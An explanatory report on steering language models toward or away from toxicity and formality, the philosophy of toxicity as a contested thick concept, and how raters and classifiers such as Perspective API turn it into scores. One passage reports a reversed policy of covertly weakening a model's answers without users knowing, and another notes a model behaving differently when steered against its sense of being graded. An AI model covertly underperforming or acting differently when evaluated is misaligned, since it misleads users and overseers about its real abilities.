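# Steering language models by toxicity and writing style: what a concept direction captures, and who decides where it points

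## What it means to steer a language model by a concept

Steering a language model means changing numbers inside it as it writes, to control the text it produces. A developer picks a concept, such as toxicity (roughly, being rude, abusive or hateful) or formality, finds a pattern in those numbers that seems to go with it, and strengthens or weakens that pattern. The text then becomes ruder or politer, more casual or more formal. Toxicity and writing style are two of the concepts researchers steer most often, and people disagree about what each covers.

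A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In each round, the text passes through a stack of processing steps called layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and passes an altered list to the next layer. Each of these lists is called an activation, and in a mid-sized model it has several thousand entries. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a person can't understand them by looking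 at the raw numbers.

A list of four thousand activations can be treated as a point in a space with four thousand dimensions. If insulting sentences tend to fall on one side of that space and their neutral rewordings on the other, the direction from the neutral group to the insulting group is a candidate "toxicity direction". To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at one or more layers each time the model produces a token. The multiple, written α, is called the steering strength. A positive α pushes the text toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away.

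Suppose a user pastes in posts from a public quarrel and asks for a short summary. A councillor, Reed, has voted to close a town library. A resident, Hale, has called Reed a corrupt coward, and Reed has called Hale a crank. An unsteered model might write, "Hale called Reed a corrupt coward over the library vote, and Reed dismissed Hale as a crank." The same model steered away from toxicity might write, "A resident and a councillor disagreed strongly about the closure of the library." Steered toward a formal style, it might write, "Mr Hale alleged corruption and a want of courage on the part of Councillor Reed, who questioned Mr Hale's credibility."

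These sentences are made up, but they differ in the ways this report examines. The second summary drops the accusation of corruption along with the insults, and that accusation may be the most important thing anyone said that week. The third keeps the accusation but changes its force, because "alleged" keeps a distance from the charge that "called" does not. A reader who sees only one version can't tell what the others contained.

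In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen open models as they summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. Sentiment, topic and reading difficulty all shifted in the intended direction. Toxicity barely changed until steering was strong enough to degrade the text, probably because the models' makers had trained them not to produce toxic text. Strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the target, then made them repeat words in loops. Invented facts were more common when the target was sentiment than when it was reading difficulty, which suggests that steering content is riskier than steering style. The experiment is a weaker test of steering away from toxicity, because ordinary news summaries already scored zero for toxicity in the figures for the smallest Llama model.

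### Where developers can shape output

Steering is one of several points at which a developer can intervene, and not the most common.

| Where the developer acts | Cost | Reversibility | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Sorting an enormous body of text before training | Requires new training | Nothing in the reply |
| Training on human preferences | Many human judgements and a large training effort | Hard, short of going back to an earlier copy | Nothing in the reply |
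| Instructions in the prompt | Almost nothing | Immediate | The user's own instructions; often not the developer's |
| Re-weighting candidate words | Extra computation for each token, often a second model | Immediate | Nothing, unless the developer discloses it |
| Changing activations | A small set of examples and access to the model's internals | Immediate, by setting α to zero | Nothing, unless the developer discloses it |

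Filtering and preference training both happen before a user sends any prompt. A developer who filters decides which text the model will never learn from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" as filtering methods, but users can learn little else about how the text was chosen. In preference training, people compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model to score well on those predictions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of adapting a model and notes that preference training makes models better at following instructions but often changes their behaviour broadly. For example, if the people comparing answers preferred calm summaries, the model will summarise every quarrel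 more calmly.

Prompting is a quick way to change a model's behavior. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, Anthropic largely fixed the problem by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message, and left the deeper correction to the training of later models. But a model may not follow its prompt. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on a thousand openings chosen because they tend to draw out toxic continuations. They scored the toxicity of the results with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from 2023, a prompt meant to prevent toxic output slightly raised the average score, from 0.18 to 0.19. That model is small and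 old, and larger ones do better. Braun and colleagues found steering stronger than prompting in small models and about equal to it in large ones. Combining steering and prompting gave more control than either alone.

Re-weighting changes the probabilities of a model's next words without changing its internals, so that "coward" becomes less likely and "critic" more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Llama-2-7b, a version without chat training, and it cut the toxicity score by about half, from 0.41 to 0.21. But perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from 6 to 174, which usually means the text is broken. Many of the replies were fragments such as "What?" and "Me too". A model can get a low toxicity score by no longer answering the question, and the score alone can't distinguish this from a non-toxic answer.

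Changing a model's activations takes little data or computation for anyone who has access to them. Zhang and colleagues needed about a hundred pairs of examples and a few minutes of computation to find a direction. In their own comparison with other methods, theirs lowered the chat model's score from 0.18 to 0.09, but lowered the score of the version without chat training only from 0.41 to 0.35. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the technique to models with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, without changing any of them or running the model an extra time. Ostermann and colleagues rate the common forms of steering as reliable, specific and easy to reverse, with mixed evidence on whether the effect carries over to new settings. Braun and colleagues, however, point to studies in which the effect varied widely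 between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Anyone can steer a model whose parameters are free to download, but customers of a closed chatbot usually have no access to its activations and can only write prompts.

The last row of the table also overlaps with the training rows. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows mathematically that a small change to a model's parameters and a small change to its activations have approximately the same effect, although the match may fail for large changes. In a case from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrote some parameters of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to improve its mathematics, and many commentators took this for a new kind of programming. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounted to steering along a fixed direction. So a developer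 can build a steering direction into the model itself. Undoing the change then means restoring the old parameters, because there is no α to set to zero.

### A short history

In 2017 researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked sentiment, and by fixing its value they could make the output more positive or negative. Ostermann and colleagues count this among the forerunners of steering. Several methods developed between 2019 and 2021 used smaller models to guide the main one. PPLM, by Dathathri and colleagues, used a small classifier to work out how to adjust the main model's internal state at each step so that the text fitted a chosen attribute. GeDi re-weighted candidate words with the help of a smaller language model trained on labelled text. DExperts re-weighted them with two models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text, and favoured words that the first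 rated as likelier than the second did. These methods could reduce toxicity without retraining the main model, but they needed more computation for each word and could make the text less fluent. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no second model. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference back in while the model wrote. Most current steering methods are variations on this subtraction.

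### Research tool or product feature

Steering, which changes a model's activations, is still mainly a research technique. Reading activations without changing them has already reached products. Google, for example, runs detectors on the activations of its Gemini models to catch misuse. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) distinguishes clearly between reading and steering, and the examples of live use it gives are of reading. One obstacle to steering in products has been speed, because the usual research tools slow a model down too much to serve many customers at once. Blum and colleagues built a system that removes most of that delay and lets an operator switch steering on or off for each request.

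The clearest case of steering in a commercial product was meant to limit help with building advanced AI systems, rather than to control toxicity or style. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, described a safeguard against people who wanted help building such systems of their own. It would work "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last is a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute) and would "not be visible to the user" (original passage preserved in Willison, 2026). A customer could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser,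 called it "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to the aim, and many objected to the concealment. Anthropic apologised and, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reversed the policy within 48 hours. In the company's apps, such requests now go to an older model and the user gets a notice.

It is unclear how much steering took place in those two days. The original passage listed steering vectors as one of three possible methods, and Anthropic now says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The company does use steering in its own testing. For example, when it steered Mythos 5 against the model's internal representation of being graded, the model communicated differently during coding tasks.

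Beyond that, the activity is experimental or comes from smaller firms. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* describes tests on two open models in which researchers added traits such as politeness and humour. IBM has released *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a free toolkit for building and comparing steering methods. The company Guide Labs has designed a model, Steerling-8B, around the technique. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that users can add or suppress concepts as the model writes. There appears to be no public evidence that any large chatbot service steers activations to control toxicity or style.

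The ethical questions can't wait, because they also apply to methods other than steering. A filter, a preference survey or a system prompt can also remove the corruption charge from the library summary, and in each case someone chose the target. But we can learn little about one method from findings about another, even within steering. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three small open models and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and goal. Side effects varied just as much. Steering meant to reduce false statements moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Results from steering small open models are therefore weak evidence about preference training or commercial models.

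Steering a model by a concept raises three questions. The first is whether a direction can represent a concept that competent people disagree about. If Hale's supporters regard "corrupt coward" as fair comment and Reed's regard it as abuse, it is unclear what a toxicity direction has captured, or whose judgment it reflects. Even the simpler assumption that one direction represents one concept is in doubt, because Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. The second question is what legitimate speech steering removes, as it removed the accusation of corruption above. The third is who gets to choose the target: the company that runs the model, a government, the person asking for the summary, or the people involved in the dispute.

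## What kind of concept toxicity is

Hale's supporters and Reed's could agree on every fact of the library quarrel and still disagree about whether "corrupt coward" was toxic. One side may be misusing the word "toxic", or the two sides may mean different things by it. Toxicity may also be a concept like art or democracy. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that such concepts have no single correct use, and that the people who use them can't avoid arguing about the proper one. He held that these arguments never end but are still real arguments, in which evidence and reasons count.

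Gallie's model was an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters call it the champions, meaning that it plays the game best. Everyone accepts that speed and direction both matter, but they disagree about how much, and no rule settles the disagreement. Even so, a brilliant display of fast bowling can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to change sides.

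Testing toxicity against this model requires a definition, and the one researchers have used most comes from Google's scoring service, Perspective API. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept but never discussed toxicity, so the right-hand column is an inference.

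| Gallie's condition | Does toxicity meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept appraises, by crediting someone with a valued achievement | In part: "toxic" appraises, but it condemns |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: Perspective gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity |
| People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves | Yes: one reader minds swearing most, another minds contempt for a group |
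| Changing circumstances alter what counts, in ways nobody can foresee | Yes: groups reclaim slurs, and people invent new coded insults |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Often, among moderators and campaigners |
| All sides acknowledge the authority of one original example | Doubtful |
| Rivalry between the sides plausibly helps to sustain what was good in that example | Doubtful |

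The first misfit is easy to repair, because toxicity can be seen as a failure of civil discussion, which people do value. The last two misfits matter more, because they involve the conditions Gallie added to separate contested concepts from confused ones, where a single word covers two or more ideas and the parties aren't really disagreeing. Rival democrats can all look back to a tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution, but people who argue about toxic comments share no such tradition. A parliament, a seminar and a football forum have different models of good argument. Gallie doubted that rivalry was beneficial even in the case of democracy, where competition over the word might just inflame existing conflicts.

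Toxicity looks like a partly confused concept with contested parts. As evidence of the confusion, *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) points out that researchers have attached the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. The usual remedy is to split the word into narrower ones, as Perspective does with its separate scores. A reader who hates swearing and a reader who hates racial contempt may then find that they don't disagree. But splitting doesn't settle the library case, because Reed's supporters will give "corrupt coward" a high insult score and Hale's will say that it is mainly an accusation.

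### Describing and condemning at once

The parts stay contested because words like "insult" and "rude" describe and evaluate at the same time. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* summarises his account. Thick concepts guide action, because calling something cruel usually gives a reason not to do it, and their correct use depends on what the world is like, because not every bad act is cruel. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little or no description.

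Perspective's definition of toxicity begins with the word "rude", which Foot (1958) used as a test case in *Moral Arguments*. She argued that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. In her view, someone who grants that a remark did this but denies that it was rude is no longer using the concept. The same is true of someone who calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door. That person is saying the word without expressing an opinion about rudeness, even an eccentric one. If Foot is right, a company can't make something rude just by writing it into a policy.

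R. M. Hare, whom Foot had criticized, replied that if a description could commit people to a condemnation, then the fact that someone comes from Germany would commit them to the contempt in the word "kraut". He thought people can accept the description and refuse the attitude. Foot had partly allowed for this. She accepted that a person may reject the whole practice of calling things polite or rude, but held that they have then left the argument about rudeness and can't win it. Some critics of content moderation are in this position, because they grant that a comment gave offence but object to having a word that implies giving offence is a fault.

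The exchange reflects a dispute about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. Hare thought they could, at least in principle. On his view, a description settles which things the word covers, and an attitude is attached to that description. Williams thought the two were inseparable. Hare's view would be convenient for anyone building a toxicity detector, because the engineer could find the description, train a program to recognise it, and leave the condemning to others.

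### Whether an outsider could learn the word

John McDowell argued in 1981 that no such description exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that if a description covered exactly the cases that a thick word covers, someone could learn to pick out those cases from the description alone, without knowing why the people who use the word care about them. The second is that nobody could do this. For example, a person with no feeling for the sexual morality behind "lewd" could not predict what its users would call lewd next.

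Suppose an outsider studying a forum for bereaved parents sees that members call swearing and mockery toxic, and lists both. Then a newcomer writes that everything happens for a reason, and several members call that toxic too. The outsider couldn't have predicted this from the list, but someone who understood what the forum was for might have.

The argument rules out a description that matches the word case for case, but a thick concept might still have separable descriptive and evaluative parts. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick word means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance" of a general description. "Selfish" would mean bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first. The description covers a range of cases, and which of them count depends on evaluation, so an outsider who had only the description would still misapply the word.

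Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) replied more directly in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They argued that right actions have something descriptive in common, and their reasoning also applies to thick words. A child hears a word applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it to new ones, mostly as other people do. The judgement plainly depends on descriptive information. An act can look wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. If the acts had no descriptive pattern in common, earlier examples would be no guide to new ones, and it would be a mystery how speakers came to agree. So some pattern must exist, even if nobody can state it.

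McDowell's defenders can answer that the likeness learners pick up is an evaluative one. Rude acts resemble one another in how they belittle people, and no list free of value words would capture that. Their opponents can reply that a learner has only sights, sounds and facts to go on, so the belittling must show up in those somehow. The dispute remains open. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds the case made by Jackson, Pettit and Smith less than compelling.

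### What follows for a trained classifier

These philosophers were writing about people, so extending their views to software is an inference. A toxicity classifier is a program trained on texts that people have rated. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the toxic examples share a pattern that a program could find given enough varied examples and the relevant information, and its mistakes would come from missing data. If McDowell is right, a program trained only on labelled sentences is in the position of an outsider. It would do well on cases like those it was trained on, but go wrong when a community extended the word to something new, as the bereaved parents did. More old examples wouldn't fix this, so the program would need new judgements from insiders indefinitely.

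Berezin and colleagues collect findings that toxicity detectors working from text alone behave like profanity filters, flag dialect and reclaimed slurs too often, and miss coded abuse. These failures seem to support McDowell, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith would also expect them if the pattern lies partly in the speaker, the audience and their history, which the detectors were not given. A fairer test would give a classifier that context and then try it on a kind of abuse that arose after its training.

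Large language models complicate the test further because they train on text in which people praise, blame, take offence and apologise. Williams allowed that an anthropologist could follow a word like "chaste" by grasping its point in imagination, without accepting it. A language model may have learned something from its training text that plays the same role. If so, its success wouldn't be evidence against McDowell, because the model wouldn't have learned the concept from description alone. Successful steering wouldn't be evidence against him either. The few examples from which a developer computes a direction can't convey the whole concept, so they must pick out something the model had already learned from people's evaluations.

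### Whose reaction counts

The second half of Perspective's definition, about leaving a discussion, doesn't specify who would leave, so it may not avoid these problems even though one can observe whether people leave. Its wording has also changed. When the service launched, Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) gave the definition as a comment "likely to make you leave", whereas the current definition uses "someone" instead of "you". The raters whose judgements trained the program answered for themselves. According to Sophos' *Google uses AI to create troll spotting tool to clean up comments* (2017), their scale ran from a "very healthy" contribution to a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one after which "I'm likely to leave this discussion".

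It matters a lot whether "likely to make someone leave" means at least one reader or most readers. Suppose each reader of a comment has a one percent chance of leaving because of it, independently of the others. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one leaves is about 87 percent, so the first reading would cover almost anything with a big enough audience. The second would miss abuse aimed at a few readers. Readers also differ systematically. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that groups with a history of being harassed were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

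A comment can also meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. Old friends on a football forum can trade insults for years without anyone leaving. A courteous, well-sourced post showing that Reed took money from a property developer might drive Reed out of the discussion within the hour. The definition excludes that post only because it also requires a comment to be "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", so the observable half can't replace the thick half.

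Raters also read the comments in online surveys, where they had no discussion to leave, so their answers were predictions about an imagined discussion. Researchers who tried Perspective on American news found it misleading for outlets that were mostly civil but expressed incivility through sarcasm, according to the conclusion reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Language model output is an even less familiar setting, because a user who asked for a summary of the library quarrel isn't taking part in it and can't leave it. Researchers who score a model's output with Perspective are applying a measure of how a comment affects a conversation where there may be no such conversation. Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but years of published results rely on its definition of toxicity.

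Berezin and colleagues propose defining toxicity relative to an audience. Their earlier paper, *On the definition of toxicity in NLP* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023), had proposed a definition based on stress that was meant to be objective. In the newer framework, toxicity is a property of an event, which consists of a message, its context and how a particular audience takes it. For each audience, ν measures how far it perceives a breach of its norms and σ measures how much stress this causes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A function, such as multiplication, combines the two and must give zero if either is zero. A weighted average over audiences then gives a score for the group.

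The difficulty now lies in choosing the weights, because they can determine whether a remark looks harmless even when the reactions to it stay the same. In an invented example, Reed perceives a severe breach in "corrupt coward" (0.9) and feels considerable stress (0.8), which gives 0.72. Hale's supporters perceive little breach and feel little stress (0.1 each), which gives 0.01. With equal weights, the remark scores 0.37. If the weights follow headcount and Reed's side makes up a tenth of the readers, it scores 0.08. If 80 percent of the weight goes to the person under attack, it scores 0.58.

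The framework usefully makes that choice visible, because it requires specifying whose interpretation a system estimates, but it can't determine whose interpretation to use. Someone who believes that women should not speak in public may sincerely perceive a breach and feel real stress when a woman does, so the event counts as toxic for that audience. Berezin and colleagues allow extra weight for vulnerable or targeted people, and they keep the measurement separate from any decision to remove a post. But deciding who is vulnerable requires a moral judgement, which measuring stress can't provide.

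### What a toxicity score could be tracking

Suppose a classifier gives "corrupt coward" a score of 0.8. Philosophers also disagree about what evaluative language does, and what the score could be evidence of depends on which view is right. The applications of these views to scores below are again inferences.

A moral realist thinks that some remarks wrong people whatever anyone believes, so ratings are fallible evidence. If every rater in 1950 had judged a joke about the stupidity of women acceptable, a classifier trained on their ratings would have learned a mistake, and their perfect agreement would have hidden it. A realist therefore has reason to prefer perceptive raters to typical ones. Reactions can still matter to a realist. Thornton's *Value judgements* describes McDowell's realism as treating moral features as part of the world but not as wholly independent of human subjectivity.

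For a relativist, a remark is toxic only by the standards of some community, so a score of 0.8 is incomplete without a specified community, just as "nine o'clock" is incomplete without a time zone. Averaging makes this worse, because if one community would score the remark 0.9 and another 0.1, the average of 0.5 is correct for neither. Berezin and colleagues come close to this position when they say their framework models "social interpretation, not metaphysical moral truth". But that is a decision about what to measure, which a realist could also accept.

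Expressivists hold that calling a remark toxic mainly expresses disapproval and invites others to share it. On this view, a toxicity score is a prediction of disapproval, which may be accurate or not. On the simplest versions of the view, the disapproval itself can't be true or false. A developer who steers a model away from high-scoring text is therefore joining in the disapproval and can't present the choice as a finding. Foot's objection to such views is that if only attitudes mattered, anyone could count anything as a reason for calling a remark rude, and people plainly can't.

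These views lead to different responses when raters split evenly. A realist would look for the mistake, perhaps by asking whether Reed was in fact corrupt. A relativist would report two scores. An expressivist would see a conflict of attitudes, which the parties may be able to negotiate but can't resolve by further measurement. All three could agree that the classifier predicts how people like its raters would respond, so making it more accurate wouldn't show which of them was right.

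### Where people agree

Much abuse raises none of these difficulties. If Hale had written, "I know where your children go to school, and I'll be waiting," hardly anyone on either side would defend it. Even Gallie, who wrote about why some disputes never end, accepted that there are moral appraisals everyone shares. Threats are especially clear because they have so much descriptive content that a reader can recognise an announcement of violence without sharing the politics of the speaker or the target. Messages urging a named person to commit suicide are nearly as clear. Perspective has separate scores for threats and severe toxicity. According to the description listed by Ecosyste.ms, the severe toxicity score is much less sensitive to mild cases such as friendly swearing.

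Even when people agree that something is toxic, they are judging the act, and the same words can perform different acts. "I'll kill you" is a joke between chess partners. A councillor who reports a threat to the police has to repeat it, and a model that summarises the report has to be able to repeat it too.

A concept can have disputed edges without being arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins, but a person of two metres is still tall. With toxicity, people also disagree about what belongs on the scale. Those who argue about "corrupt coward" disagree about this rather than about where the phrase falls on an agreed scale. In particular, they disagree about whether harshness toward someone in public office counts the same as harshness toward a neighbour. Nearly everyone would agree with a developer who steers a model away from making threats, but that agreement doesn't extend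 to removing Hale's accusation, which needs its own justification.

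## How toxicity is turned into labels and scores

Hale posts "Reed is a corrupt coward" under a newspaper article about the library. Within a second, before anyone has read the comment, a toxicity classifier gives it a score of 0.8. The score is a prediction based on judgements that raters made years earlier about other people's comments.

### From a comment to a number

Before a classifier can be trained, people have to rate comments, and someone has to tell them what to look for. According to Perspective API's documentation, Jigsaw has published two sets of ratings, one covering about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and the other about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017. The Civil Comments raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue and Vance (2026) explain in *"You" Is Not Toxic*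 that these raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to.

The instructions can determine the label regardless of the rater's opinion. Raters following a form in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) must call a comment toxic if it contains anything on a list that includes profanity, insults and threats. "Coward" is an insult, so they must call Hale's comment toxic, whatever they think of Reed. Other researchers ask raters for their own opinion. Agreement under a strict form shows that raters can apply the same rule, but they might still disagree about whether the rule is right.

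Someone then has to combine the ratings. In this invented example, five people rate two comments from 0 (not toxic) to 3 (very toxic), and a rating of 2 or more counts as a vote for "toxic".

| | "Reed is a corrupt coward" | "Typical councillor" |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Majority vote | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Full distribution | 60% at 0, 40% at 3 | 80% at 1, 20% at 2 |

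The majority vote discards the ratings of the two people who found Hale's comment very toxic. Their ratings still affect the average, but a comment that splits its readers can have the same average as one that mildly bothers them all. The distribution of ratings distinguishes these cases but doesn't identify the two dissenters, so a developer who wanted to know whether both dissenters had served on a council would also need the raters' details.

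The result of a majority vote also depends on how many people vote. Most Civil Comments entries have four raters, and Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of them say so. Suppose 40 percent of all readers would call Hale's comment toxic. Four randomly chosen raters would label it toxic 52 percent of the time, and five raters only 32 percent of the time, because two votes are enough among four but not among five. Split votes are common. In a set of 9,649 texts that Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, five people judged whether each text was offensive, and on average about one rater in six disagreed with the majority.

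Next, a developer trains a program to predict the labels from the text. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind Perspective, described the resulting score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to fit a collection in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily mean that eight in ten people would call the comment toxic, although VentureBeat explained the scores in much this way in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

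That adjustment matters a lot when toxic comments are rare. Suppose that four out of five comments scoring 0.8 in the half-and-half collection are toxic, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Raters labeled as toxic only 7.6 percent of the Civil Comments entries that Yue and Vance studied. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply 4 by the odds that any given comment there is toxic, 0.076/0.924. The result is about 0.33, so only about a quarter of the comments with the same score would be toxic.

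The last step is to apply a threshold, which turns the score back into a yes or no. Many studies of language models count anything above 0.5 as toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) used 0.7 for one analysis and 0.8 for others, so it would not count a reply that scores 0.6 as toxic.

### Who disagrees, and why

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) conducted an early study of who the dissenters are, *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 hand-picked posts, and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). People who strongly favoured unrestricted speech also gave these posts lower ratings. Traditionalists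 found swearing more offensive, but the correlation was weaker (0.25).

Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race. Black and white raters both found the anti-Black posts highly offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, and their ratings of posts in African American English did not differ. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found broadly similar but smaller effects. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores in what they call a pilot. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

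These findings complicate the case for listening to dissenters, because the two people whose labels a majority vote discards may belong to the group under attack or may be prejudiced against it. Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves both kinds of judgement, and a developer who wants to weight them differently has to defend that choice on moral grounds.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people per language rate nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with the surrounding conversation in view. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a comment might be toxic, kappa averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The English and Dutch raters, who were experts, did not agree more than the students who rated the other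 languages.

Schouten and colleagues then looked for the causes of the raters' disagreements on 47 English comments. Some disagreements were slips. In others, both answers were right. For example, one rater thought a comment about Turkey's earthquake was about harm to Muslim Turks, another thought it was about President Erdoğan's behaviour, and it was about both. Once they had corrected the slips and merged compatible answers, the raters agreed at least 72 percent of the time on every question, up from as little as 34 percent. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each side accepted as reasonable. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because all three raters had already found the 47 comments toxic in what they implied and were only explaining what the comments meant. The raters also judged the causes of their own disagreements.

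Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separated the causes of disagreement without asking raters for explanations. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by 123 people. For each rater, they trained a small model that reproduced the ratings with simple rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Comparing these rules with rules learned from experts' ratings showed where a rater differed from the experts and suggested why.

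Raters can disagree because of error, ambiguity or different values. Some raters misunderstood the task and called a harmless reply unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others disagreed because the instructions did not specify whether a chatbot may dodge a harmful remark without objecting to it. Differences between groups of raters suggested different values. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

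Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. Suppose raters are judging a model's summary that reads, "Hale called Reed a corrupt coward." A rater who marks it toxic because Hale was rude has judged Hale instead of the model, and better training would help. If the instructions don't mention quotation, the developer can add a sentence about it. But if two raters understand the task and disagree about how much abuse a councillor should have to put up with, neither training nor clearer wording will resolve their disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values often overlap. For example, the developer could clarify the instructions by exempting accusations against officials, but that would mean siding with Hale's supporters.

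Their study also shows that majority votes discard some groups' judgments. For most demographic groups, it found rules that picked out replies the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the majority's. However, their models contain only reasons to call a reply unsafe, so adding rules can only make the policy stricter. The method could include the judgment of an outvoted reader who finds "corrupt coward" abusive, but not of one who finds it fair.

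### Whether the score measures toxicity

A measurement has construct validity to the degree that it captures the concept it is named after. A bathroom scale can give consistent readings and still be a poor measure of health. Hartmann and colleagues apply the usual social science procedure to Perspective. In this procedure, researchers start with a broad concept, choose an explicit definition of it, and build an instrument that fits the definition, and they need separate evidence for each step.

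Perspective defines toxicity on the assumption that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced their time on social media, so toxicity apparently keeps some readers there. The definition could still hold, because a comment can drive out its target while entertaining everyone else. But a single score doesn't show which readers would leave.

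Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for raters were broader than the published definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but the instructions accepted either one. So the old friends' insults on the football forum can count as toxic, and so can the courteous post that drives Reed out of the discussion. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

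Researchers can also check validity by comparing scores with independent judgements. Perspective's best F1 score was 0.33 out of 1 when compared with researchers' own coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real cases found. Because incivility and toxicity are different concepts, this result counts more against using Perspective to study incivility than against its validity for toxicity. But high agreement with toxicity datasets would prove little, because their labels usually come from the same rating scheme as Perspective's. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, a difference that is hard to justify under any definition of toxicity.

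### Perspective's decade as a standard

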